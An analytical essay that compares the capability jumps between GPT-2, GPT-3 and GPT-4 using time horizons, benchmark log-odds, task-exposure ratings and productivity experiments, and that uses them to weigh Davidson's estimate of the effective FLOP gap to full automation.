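chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

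Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person exactly h.

METR's original figures, reprinted on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*, are 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. METR first put GPT-4 at about 5 minutes. METR (2026) later lowered this to about 3.5 minutes but didn't re-estimate GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the original figures are more consistent.

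The average success rates behind these horizons are simpler to interpret:

| Tasks | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (1 to 30 seconds) | 40% | 65% | 98% |
| Longer software tasks (1 minute to 30 hours) | 0% (assumed) | 0% | 23% |

METR entered zeros for GPT-2 on the longer tasks because it can't read enough text at once to attempt them. That seems safe, since GPT-3 scored zero on them too. The GPT-3 figures come from a stand-in, davinci-002, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original. Some of the short tasks are multiple choice, and the curve doesn't account for the 25 percent chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

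A bigger problem is that METR has few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, the range that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 crosses. It also timed people differently on either side of the gap. For the short tasks, METR staff used an app that left out the time spent on general instructions. For the longer ones, outside contractors worked with the clock running throughout. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent 25 to 75 percent of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of the measured time was such overhead, excluding it would cut GPT-4's horizon from 5 minutes to 2.5.

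The choice of task matters even more. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the difference to optimistic estimates of how quickly people could fix the easier bugs. The range is wider outside software, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude.

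### The same jumps in three units

The simplest unit for comparing the jumps is percentage points. On MMLU, scores rose 11.5 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (32.4% to 43.9%) and 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (43.9% to 86.4%).

Statisticians often prefer log-odds, which compare the chance of a right answer with the chance of a wrong one:

log-odds = ln(share right ÷ share wrong)

For GPT-3, that is ln(43.9 ÷ 56.1) = −0.25. GPT-2 comes to −0.74 and GPT-4 to 1.85, so the gains are 0.49 and 2.09.

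This still gives credit for lucky guesses. To remove it, one can estimate the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, on the assumption that it guesses blindly on the rest:

share known = (score − 25) ÷ 75

That gives 9.9 percent for GPT-2, 25.2 percent for GPT-3 and 81.9 percent for GPT-4. In log-odds, the gain is 1.12 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 2.60 from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Time horizons grow multiplicatively, so it is natural to measure each jump in doublings. The horizon doubled log₂(8.9 ÷ 2.4) = 1.9 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and log₂(300 ÷ 8.9) = 5.1 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

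| Scale | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR short tasks, percentage points | 25 | 33 | 1.3 |
| MMLU, log-odds corrected for guessing | 1.12 | 2.60 | 2.3 |
| Time horizon, doublings | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, percentage points | 11.5 | 42.5 | 3.7 |
| MMLU, log-odds | 0.49 | 2.09 | 4.3 |
| METR longer tasks, percentage points | 0 | 23 | undefined |

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in every row. GPT-3 was undertrained, which shifted effective compute into the later jump and may explain some of the difference.

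But this order depends on using GPT-2's fine-tuned score. If GPT-2 had been tested with prompting and had scored 25.9 percent, as the smallest GPT-3 did, its score corrected for guessing would be 1.2 percent, a log-odds of −4.41. The gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would then be 3.3, larger than the 2.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If it had scored 24.9 percent, like the second-smallest GPT-3, its corrected score would be negative and have no log-odds. When scores are near chance, a one-point difference, which is mostly luck, can change which jump looks larger.

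The doublings have a different weakness in that they track elapsed time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days on average between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, horizons would double 2.4 times in the 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 4.9 times in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, close to the measured 1.9 and 5.1. Some agreement is expected because these models were used in calculating the average. Algorithms and tuning improve over time as compute grows, and a count of doublings can't separate their effects from those of compute.

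### Why accuracy compresses at the ends

Log-odds are useful because a one-point gain in accuracy reflects different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. A model that is right half the time can barely answer many questions and narrowly misses many others, so a small improvement changes a lot of answers. At 98 percent, the model misses only a few hard questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. Near zero, a model can improve a good deal and still fail almost every question.

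If scores follow a logistic curve, adding 1 to the log-odds takes a score from 50 to 73 percent, from 90 to 96, or from 99 to 99.6. METR's short tasks show how gains shrink near 100 percent, with GPT-3.5 scoring 95 percent and GPT-4 scoring 98. On METR's longer software tasks, the same two models went from 1 percent to 23.

Because scores are compressed near 100 percent, percentage points are useless for counting future jumps. Adding another 42.5 points to GPT-4's MMLU score would give 129 percent, while adding another 2.09 in log-odds would give 98 percent, which is possible but above the estimate for human experts.

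A perfect score has infinite log-odds, and Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. An infinite distance can't be divided by the size of a jump, so log-odds and time-horizon doublings are useful for comparing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 with each other but much less useful for measuring how far is left to full automation.

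### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers disagree about what the flat stretch at the bottom of these scales means. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are emergent, meaning that only larger models have them and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller ones. One of their examples was MMLU, on which GPT-3 beat chance only at its full size.

OpenAI's technical report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In the task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out.

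In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Most of the claimed sudden gains in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, were on measures that give no partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct string of digits, the sudden rise became steady. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models did slightly better than chance on tasks they had seemed unable to do.

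A made-up example shows how all-or-nothing scoring has this effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token has to be right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the left column. Someone who saw only the right column would think that it had suddenly learned the task.

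OpenAI's own forecasts support the case for steady progress. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final prediction error (the "loss") on a body of computer code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, by averaging the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, which registers improvement even when a model rarely succeeds. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method can't forecast an ability that smaller models never show.

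Fine-tuning makes the jump on MMLU look less sudden too. The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, has 60 million parameters and scored 29.3 percent, while a prompted GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored at about chance level. Some of GPT-3's apparent jump at full size may have come from better interpretation of the prompt.

The steadier measures are the better guide to how much a jump improved a model, because one can extrapolate them, but they don't show when a model becomes useful. A bookkeeper can't use a total with one wrong digit, and Davidson's test of whether AI can "readily perform" a task is also pass or fail. The share of work that AI can do could therefore rise in steps even if the underlying skill rises smoothly.

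### What people thought at the time

People who used the early models formed opinions about the jumps before most of these measurements existed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after GPT-3 came out in 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen described the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a change in kind. GPT-2 could already generate impressive text, but he had fine-tuned it to get poetry. GPT-3 could write poems, do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve SAT analogies from a prompt with a few examples. It also wrote JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked.

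Gwern thought it odd that the standard benchmarks had largely missed how flexible GPT-3's output was. Its scores on tests such as LAMBADA or WinoGrande would not have led him to expect it. He argued that the gains from scale showed no sign of running out, and that developers should try models 100 to 1,000 times larger.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepted that more compute would keep lowering the loss, and that a model with a low enough loss would have to be very capable. But he doubted that models would get smarter fast enough as the loss fell for this to matter. If the abilities people care about need 100 more orders of magnitude of compute, it makes little difference that they would arrive eventually.

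People who expected fast progress relied on the claim that GPT-3 was much smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought prompting was a poor way to establish that. A small model may be able to do a task but fail to recognize it from the prompt. Larger models get better at both, and observers tend to attribute the whole gain to better ability at the task itself. His example was BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a prompted GPT-3 on most of the tasks OpenAI had used to compare them, although it usually had more examples.

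He predicted that larger models would automate routine language work but "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". He published the post as an unfinished draft and noted that he no longer agreed with all of it.

GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with that prediction. It completed 23 percent of METR's longer software tasks, while GPT-3 completed none, and later models have completed tasks that take people hours. Gwern's expectation that scaling would keep improving models looks better in hindsight. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of lower loss, because developers also improved post-training. Nostalgebraist's complaint about prompting still applies to the MMLU scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

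## Converting capability into a share of paid work

Test scores and time horizons show that each GPT generation improved on the last, but the effective FLOP gap starts at a 20 percent share of paid work. Comparing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 with that starting point requires an estimate of each model's task share, which nobody has measured. The nearest substitutes are AI revenue, ratings of individual tasks, and experiments on people who use the models to do their jobs. The resulting estimates differ widely because each method measures something slightly different from task share.

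### What AI earns

Davidson uses the value of labour to convert money into task share. The calculation is the one that values a fifth of cognitive work at about $10 trillion a year:

value of 1 percent of cognitive tasks ≈ $100 trillion × 0.5 × 0.01 = $500 billion a year

He found estimates of the whole AI market ranging from $10 billion to $100 billion, which is 0.02 to 0.2 percent of the $50 trillion that goes to labour. He allowed that AI might add more to world output than its sellers earn, but it would have to add about $500 billion a year to account for even 1 percent of tasks. He concluded that the AI of the time could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks. GPT-3 had been on sale for about two years by mid-2022, so his conclusion covers it.

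This judgment also affects his estimate of the gap. When Davidson ran his model many times with randomly drawn inputs, he redrew any set that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of research and development. Redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs.

Revenue can badly understate how much work AI does, because software usually costs less than the labour it replaces. If a firm pays $2,000 a year for a system that does $40,000 worth of clerical work, the seller's revenue is a twentieth of the value of the work. If all AI were priced at that ratio, a $100 billion market would correspond to $2 trillion of work, or 4 percent of tasks. Revenue can also overstate AI's work, because some of it comes from firms that are only trying the technology out.

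Revenue also lags behind capability. It reflects work that firms have already handed over, while "readily perform" includes work they could hand over within a year if they made it a priority. GPT-4 had earned almost nothing on the day it came out, though it could readily perform the same share of tasks then as a year later. For a new model, the money rule is therefore closer to a lower limit. AI revenue has grown a great deal since 2022, but much of that growth came from later models.

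The $500 billion figure is a simplification. In a simplified version of Davidson's growth model without machines and buildings, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies world output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the tasks that remain. With unlimited AI workers, the multiple is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 1 percent of tasks would therefore add between $1 trillion and $3 trillion a year. If these higher figures are right, a given boost to the economy corresponds to a smaller share of tasks than the simple rule implies.

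### Rating tasks one at a time

Instead of waiting for firms to adopt AI, one can go through a list of tasks and ask whether a model could help with each. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, did this for the US economy. They used O*NET, a database that describes 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average expertise needs for a task without lowering the quality. Each task got one of three labels:

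- **No exposure:** the model would not halve the time.
- **Direct exposure:** a chat window alone would halve the time.
- **Exposure with added software:** a chat window would not be enough, but someone could build software around the model that would halve the time.

The team and annotators who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the tasks by hand. The team also had an early version of GPT-4 label them.

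| Share of tasks exposed | Human labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| With a chat window alone | 15% | 14% |
| Counting tasks that need added software as half | 31% | 35% |
| Counting them in full | 47% | 56% |

These figures describe a model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The raters had in mind the GPT-3.5 models then available through ChatGPT, and their instructions limited the model to about 2,000 words of input. But Eloundou and colleagues had seen GPT-4's capabilities and wrote that these strongly motivated their work. They have no comparable figures for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so their ratings can't show how much the jump from one model to the next added.

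Exposure is a much weaker condition than "readily perform", so the 47 percent figure doesn't show that a GPT-3.5-class model is far past the start of the effective FLOP gap.

When AI halves the time a task takes, the worker still does the other half. *Takeoff speeds report* defines tasks as the smallest subtasks of a job, so that AI either can or can't do each one. On that definition, halving the time for a task means that AI does about half of its subtasks, so with 15 percent exposure, AI does about 7.5 percent of the work. The true figure could be higher, because a task counted as exposed if AI saved at least half the time. When the team checked its own labels, the threshold roughly matched whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

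The added software was also mostly hypothetical. Raters had to judge whether it was "easy to imagine" such software, and one of their worked examples was negotiating a contract. Each side could write down its position and a model could resolve the dispute, with the caveat that many people would first have to agree to use new tools. In another example, a model could suggest a diagnosis and write a prescription for an allergy, but a doctor would still have to make the decision. Both tasks count as exposed, although an organisation would struggle to hand either one to AI within a year.

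The raters' labels may also be inaccurate. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they guessed that real time savings would be slightly or significantly lower than the labels implied. The human labels and GPT-4's agreed on direct exposure for 80.8 percent of tasks, but both put about 85 percent of tasks in the unexposed group, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two was only 0.22. GPT-4's labels ranked mathematicians highest, with 100 percent of their tasks directly exposed, while the human labels ranked interpreters and translators highest, at 76.5 percent.

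Two differences in how the totals are calculated have the opposite effect. Task share weights tasks by pay, and Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid occupations, so weighting by pay would probably raise their figures. O*NET also includes physical work, and the team found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roofers' helpers. Davidson counts only the cognitive part of such jobs, so the same exposed tasks would make up a larger share of Davidson's total.

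A later version of the paper, published in *Science* as *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that simple chat access to a language model would affect more than half of the tasks in only 1.8 percent of jobs. With added software, that rises to just over 46 percent of jobs. In the toy model where automating a job is useless until AI can do most of it, chat access alone would automate almost no jobs.

### Timing people at work

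Experiments time the work instead of relying on raters' guesses. Two by the economist Ali Merali are unusually relevant here because they compare models trained with different amounts of compute, whereas most earlier experiments compared one model with no model.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) summarises several earlier studies of productivity gains from language models. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents who used a tool built on a GPT model from 2020 or 2021, and found a 14 percent productivity gain. Merali estimates that the model took around 10²³ FLOP to train, which makes it GPT-3-class. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave people professional writing tasks and found a gain of about 40 percent from ChatGPT, whose model Merali estimates took around 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4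 produced double-digit gains on some common consulting tasks and no benefit on others.

The experiments used different jobs, so one can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the models. This applies both to the apparent steady rise with compute before GPT-4 and to GPT-4's departure from that trend.

For his own experiment, Merali recruited 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Professional translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for good grades. Unaided translators took almost exactly ten minutes per text. Those with a model took just under seven minutes, 31 percent less, and their grades were slightly higher, though that difference could have been due to chance.

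Merali's 2025 follow-up, which shares the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks were longer and included revising a financial report, analysing an A/B test and making slides.

| | Translation | Consulting, data analysis and management |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | Over 500 |
| Average time per task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
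| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Time saved per GPT jump (70-fold) | 22.7% | About 11% |

The 11 percent figure comes from compounding the 6.3 percent over a 70-fold increase in compute, the size of jump that Merali uses for the translators. A jump in compute therefore cuts the time people need for work that suits a language model by roughly a tenth to a quarter. The gain is real but much less dramatic than one would expect from the leap in exam scores between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

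The gains from using models also varied across workers and tasks. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time taken by 21.1 percent among translators who had been slower than average on the first text, and by 4.9 percent among the faster ones. In the later experiment, Merali separated analysis and writing from "agentic" tasks, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it, or extracting data from several PDFs of more than 100 pages. Access to any model raised basic earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.18 on agentic tasks, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants had only a text chat window with limited access to tools, so a model with better software around it might have done more.

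An experiment of this kind measures how much faster people work with AI, and a translator who is 31 percent faster still has to attend to every text. It can also understate how much the models have improved. Merali found that the quality of the models' unaided work rose with compute, while the quality of the work people did with them stayed flat. He attributes this to people stopping once the result is good enough, which hides part of the improvement. The choice of tasks biases the results upward, since researchers mostly pick work they expect AI to help with, and translation is among the most exposed occupations on Eloundou and colleagues' list.

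### Tuning and the chat window

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI made its models far more useful in a way that took hardly any training compute. This is the largest confound in using the jump to GPT-4 to estimate the effect of additional compute.

The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it often failed to do what a request asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a hand-picked example. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more story requests, about children instead of a frog. InstructGPT, the tuned version, wrote the story.

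OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and tuned GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that the second model ranked highly. Most of the prompts came from people using early versions of the system, and nearly half of the prompts were requests to write something.

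Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. Including a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt reduced that to 71 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned a version with only 1.3 billion parameters, and raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The small model had fewer parameters than GPT-2. If OpenAI trained it on as much text as GPT-3, it took about 1/135 of GPT-3's compute, which is about the difference in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For these raters and prompts, tuning mattered more than that difference in compute.

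Tuning took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that the full procedure for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Tuning therefore added 1.6 percent to the compute, or less than 0.01 OOMs. The first step, training the model to imitate the contractors' answers, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

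Raters' preferences don't exactly match what an employer would pay for, and raters agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Tuning did make the models more reliable in a way that matters at work. When the answer should have come only from the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But tuning initially lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and the team only partly fixed this. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons.

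The small tuned model's win also doesn't show that it could do everything GPT-3 could. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested whether models could infer a task's instruction from a few examples. The largest InstructGPT reached at least 75 percent of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while the original GPT-3 was far behind people throughout. At smaller sizes, the tuned models had no clear advantage over the untuned ones. Tuning seems to have made large models' abilities much easier to use but to have helped small models less, which had fewer abilities to begin with.

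The chat window also increased use of the models, and a better interface takes no training compute. Eloundou and colleagues point out that developers already had access to versions of the underlying model when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but use "skyrocketed" only after there was a simple page to type into.

Davidson's definition allows up to a year for adapting work to the AI, so GPT-3's task share depends on whether tuning counts as adaptation. If it does, GPT-3 could readily perform everything its tuned version could, and its task share in 2020 was higher than it appeared. If it doesn't, much of the improvement people noticed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was an increase in task share with almost no increase in compute. The table at the end of this section therefore lists GPT-3 both with and without tuning, and the tuned version is the one to compare with GPT-4.

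### Where the three models sit

The ratings cover the whole economy but exaggerate what AI does for each task. The experiments measure the saving but cover only a few tasks. Multiplying them together corrects some of the faults of each:

task share ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of labour saved on those tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu used these two quantities in 2024 to forecast AI's effect on productivity. As Merali describes the calculation, Acemoglu took 19.9 percent as the share of tasks exposed, based on the ratings by Eloundou's team. For the saving he took 27 percent, the average of the customer-support and writing results. The product is 5.4 percent of work. (Acemoglu went on to adjust for labour's share of costs, which matters for economic growth but not for task share.)

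Merali argues that both savings would have been larger with better models. In his translation data, a model of the size used in customer support would give 54.9 percent of the benefit of the best model he tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of ChatGPT's size would give 72.8 percent. If other work follows the same proportions, which is a big assumption, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4's class of compute, would save 25.5 percent in customer support and 54.9 percent in writing. The next table multiplies each saving by three of the exposure figures.

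| Share of tasks exposed | GPT-3-class support tool (14% saved) | ChatGPT on writing (40% saved) | GPT-4-class models (25.5% to 54.9% saved, extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (chat window alone) | 2.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% to 8.2% |
| 19.9% (Acemoglu's figure) | 2.8% | 8.0% | 5.1% to 10.9% |
| 47% (all the imagined software) | 6.6% | 18.8% | 12.0% to 25.8% |

The top two rows are more believable than the bottom row, which assumes that organisations could build and adopt every piece of imagined software within a year, and that this software would save as much time as a chat window saves on writing. The weak results on agentic tasks are evidence against this, since extra software matters most for those tasks. A reader who accepts both assumptions can still put GPT-4 above 20 percent.

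The figures also need adjusting for physical work. If a quarter of the work in the ratings has no cognitive part, removing it raises every figure by a third, so the 10.9 percent in the middle row becomes about 15 percent. The top ends of the ranges below include this adjustment.

| Model | Defensible task share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Under 0.1% | It wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and specialised systems did better at practical tasks |
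| GPT-3 as first released | Under 1% | Davidson's verdict on all AI in 2022, and the skill it took to prompt the model |
| GPT-3 after tuning | 0.5% to 4% | The customer-support result applied to all directly exposed tasks, with a lower end that allows for the money rule |
| GPT-4 | 2% to 15% | The top two rows of the previous table, with a lower end that assumes GPT-4 saved no more time than the GPT-3-class tool |

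These ranges are judgements, and the one for GPT-2 is little more than an impression, because none of these experiments or ratings tested it as a tool for paid work. The ranking is much more reliable than the ranges.

GPT-4 falling below 20 percent also fits a guess Davidson made before its release. He thought a training run 300 times larger than the largest at the time, or about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would still fall short of 20 percent. Even if GPT-4's algorithms were twenty times as efficient as those of 2020, its training run would come to only about 4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

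On this evidence, all three models could automate less than 20 percent of cognitive work. The two jumps between them show how much compute it took to go from almost nothing to perhaps a tenth of that work. People use them to estimate the compute needed to go from a fifth to all of it, which neither jump measures directly.

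## Counting the jumps between 20 percent and all tasks

Using the GPT jumps as evidence about the effective FLOP gap requires judging how many improvements as large as the one between two GPT models would take AI from doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Davidson guessed about two. Other writers have made similar counts, though several use different start or end points.

### Davidson's calculation, line by line

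The argument takes up only a few lines of the *Takeoff speeds report*:

1. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, with algorithms about 3 times as efficient. The jump was therefore about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute.
2. People who have used both models can judge how much better GPT-3 was. Davidson thought the difference was "pretty big".
3. Once AI can readily perform 20 percent of language-based tasks, about two more improvements of that size would let it readily perform all of them. Two jumps of 2.5 OOMs make 5 OOMs.
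4. Better scaling laws would make each jump cheaper, which cuts the 5 OOMs to about 4.
5. Covering the whole economy is harder than covering one domain, so the best guess from this line of evidence goes back up to about 5 OOMs, with 4 as a soft lower bound.

| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 100 times | OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 and outside estimates for GPT-2 |
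| Efficiency ratio | 3 times | An assumption within the range of published estimates |
| Size of the improvement | "Pretty big" | Davidson's impression of the two models |
| Improvements still needed | About two | Intuition |
| Cut for better scaling laws | 5 OOMs to 4 | A measured effect, with a rough allowance for its size |
| Increase for the rest of the economy | 4 OOMs to 5 | Judgement |

The third step is the weakest, and Davidson called it his "extremely rough sense". He also warned that the gap between two GPT models is hard to compare with the gap between strong and weak human workers. People may be worse at noticing differences between systems much less capable than themselves. If so, GPT-3 was a bigger improvement than it looked, and fewer than two more jumps of that size might be enough to get from 20 percent of tasks to all of them.

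Davidson checked his impression against scaling papers, in which about 2 orders of magnitude more compute raised scores on large collections of benchmarks by roughly 10 to 40 percent. If those are percentage points, two such jumps would add 20 to 80 points. Going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them takes 80 points, so two jumps would be enough only at the top of that range, and only if the share of tasks AI can do rose by as many points as benchmark scores did.

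The cut in the fourth step is easier to defend. GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, so it used up to about 3.7 times as much compute as its performance required. Dividing the 300-fold increase in effective compute by 3.7 leaves about 80-fold, or 1.9 OOMs. Two jumps of that size come to 3.8 OOMs, close to Davidson's 4. He also thought developers might have even better scaling laws by the time AI was crossing the gap.

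Strictly, though, his definition compares the two systems using 2020 algorithms, and developers in 2020 were still following the wasteful recipe. The cut makes sense for estimating how long it will take to get from 20 percent to all tasks, as long as the better recipe isn't counted again as growth in effective compute.

Davidson used evidence from the board game Go to move from 4 OOMs back to 5. An intermediate amateur and the world's best player are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's AlphaGo 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range therefore took four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. If the range starts just below professional level, crossing it took about 1 OOM.

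Davidson put more weight on Go than on the GPT models because Go allows a better-grounded comparison with people. His conclusion of 5 OOMs is 1 OOM higher than the GPT estimate and 4 higher than the Go estimate. He reasoned that both estimates must be too low because they leave out how uneven AI's abilities are across different kinds of work, but he gave no calculation for the adjustment.

He gave this line of evidence a weight of 3 out of 5. Comparisons with animal and human brains pointed to smaller gaps, as did the difficulty of automating a job piecemeal. Together they brought his overall best guess down to 4 OOMs.

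### The spread between easy and hard benchmarks

A second estimate from the GPT models doesn't depend on how impressive GPT-3 felt. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected how well larger successors to GPT-3 would do on existing benchmarks. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smaller versions didn't perform as well as possible for the compute they used. Finnveden therefore related each benchmark score to the model's prediction error, then used OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to work out how much compute would reduce the error further.

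Davidson compared the compute at which the first and last benchmarks would pass 90 percent. Like the effective FLOP gap, this comparison measures how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest. Extending the trends as straight lines gave a difference of about 4 orders of magnitude, and using S-shaped curves gave about 5.

He then left out the benchmark for text completion, which is nearly what GPT models train to do, and the estimate fell to about 4 OOMs. Adjusting for compute-optimal scaling lowered it to 3. Finally, he added 2 OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work varies much more in difficulty.

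The result is 5 OOMs, or two jumps of 2.5 OOMs each, the same as the first count. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2 of the 5 OOMs are an allowance that Davidson called tentative. Without that allowance, the benchmarks suggest little more than one jump.

### One jump looks like too few

Scott Alexander reviewed Davidson's work on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was perhaps smaller than the jump from AI that can do a fifth of jobs to AI that can do all of them. That suggests going from a fifth of jobs to all of them would take more than the 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

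This estimate covers the same gap as Davidson's, but it gives only a lower limit of one jump. Alexander's figure of 2 OOMs is for raw compute. In effective compute, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was closer to 3 OOMs, so the same judgement implies a gap of more than 3. Accepting that judgement rules out the lower part of Davidson's range, which starts at 1 OOM.

Alexander's impression is as subjective as Davidson's. It may also overstate the effect of compute, because GPT-4 had benefited from tuning that the first GPT-3 lacked. If tuning accounts for part of the improvement Alexander saw, going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them would take even more compute.

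### Counting from GPT-4 instead of from 20 percent

Many people who count jumps want to know how far GPT-4 is from AI that can do everything. The effective FLOP gap starts at a different place:

effective FLOP gap = distance from GPT-4 to full automation − distance from GPT-4 to 20 percent of tasks

If full automation is 6 OOMs beyond GPT-4 and the 20 percent mark is 2 OOMs beyond it, the gap is 4 OOMs.

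An exchange about a 2023 forecast by Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, shows how people count the jumps. The forecast drew on a method for setting an upper bound on compute requirements, proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023). Barnett and Besiroglu estimated how much compute a model would need to imitate a person over a long stretch of work so well that a trained expert could not tell the difference. This is an upper bound because a model may be able to do the work long before it can pass that test.

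One commenter objected that the forecast used such an upper limit as its best guess. The forecast's most likely requirement for transformative AI was around 10³⁵ FLOP, which is five jumps of 2 OOMs each beyond the roughly 10²⁵ used for GPT-4. The commenter thought two more jumps, the same distance as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, was more reasonable.

Barnett replied that his central estimate was below the upper limit, at 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, or 7 OOMs beyond GPT-4. He also said he was counting effective compute, in which the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like 3 OOMs, so his estimate came to about 2.3 jumps. The two nearly agreed on the number of jumps but differed by 3 OOMs on the compute, mostly because they used different units.

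Neither was estimating Davidson's gap. Barnett called AI transformative if it pushed world output or energy use 30 percent above its previous peak within a year, or if fewer than a billion people remained alive. The economic part of that definition may not require AI to do every cognitive task.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the count in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He argued that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce models that outperform experts with PhDs.

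| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

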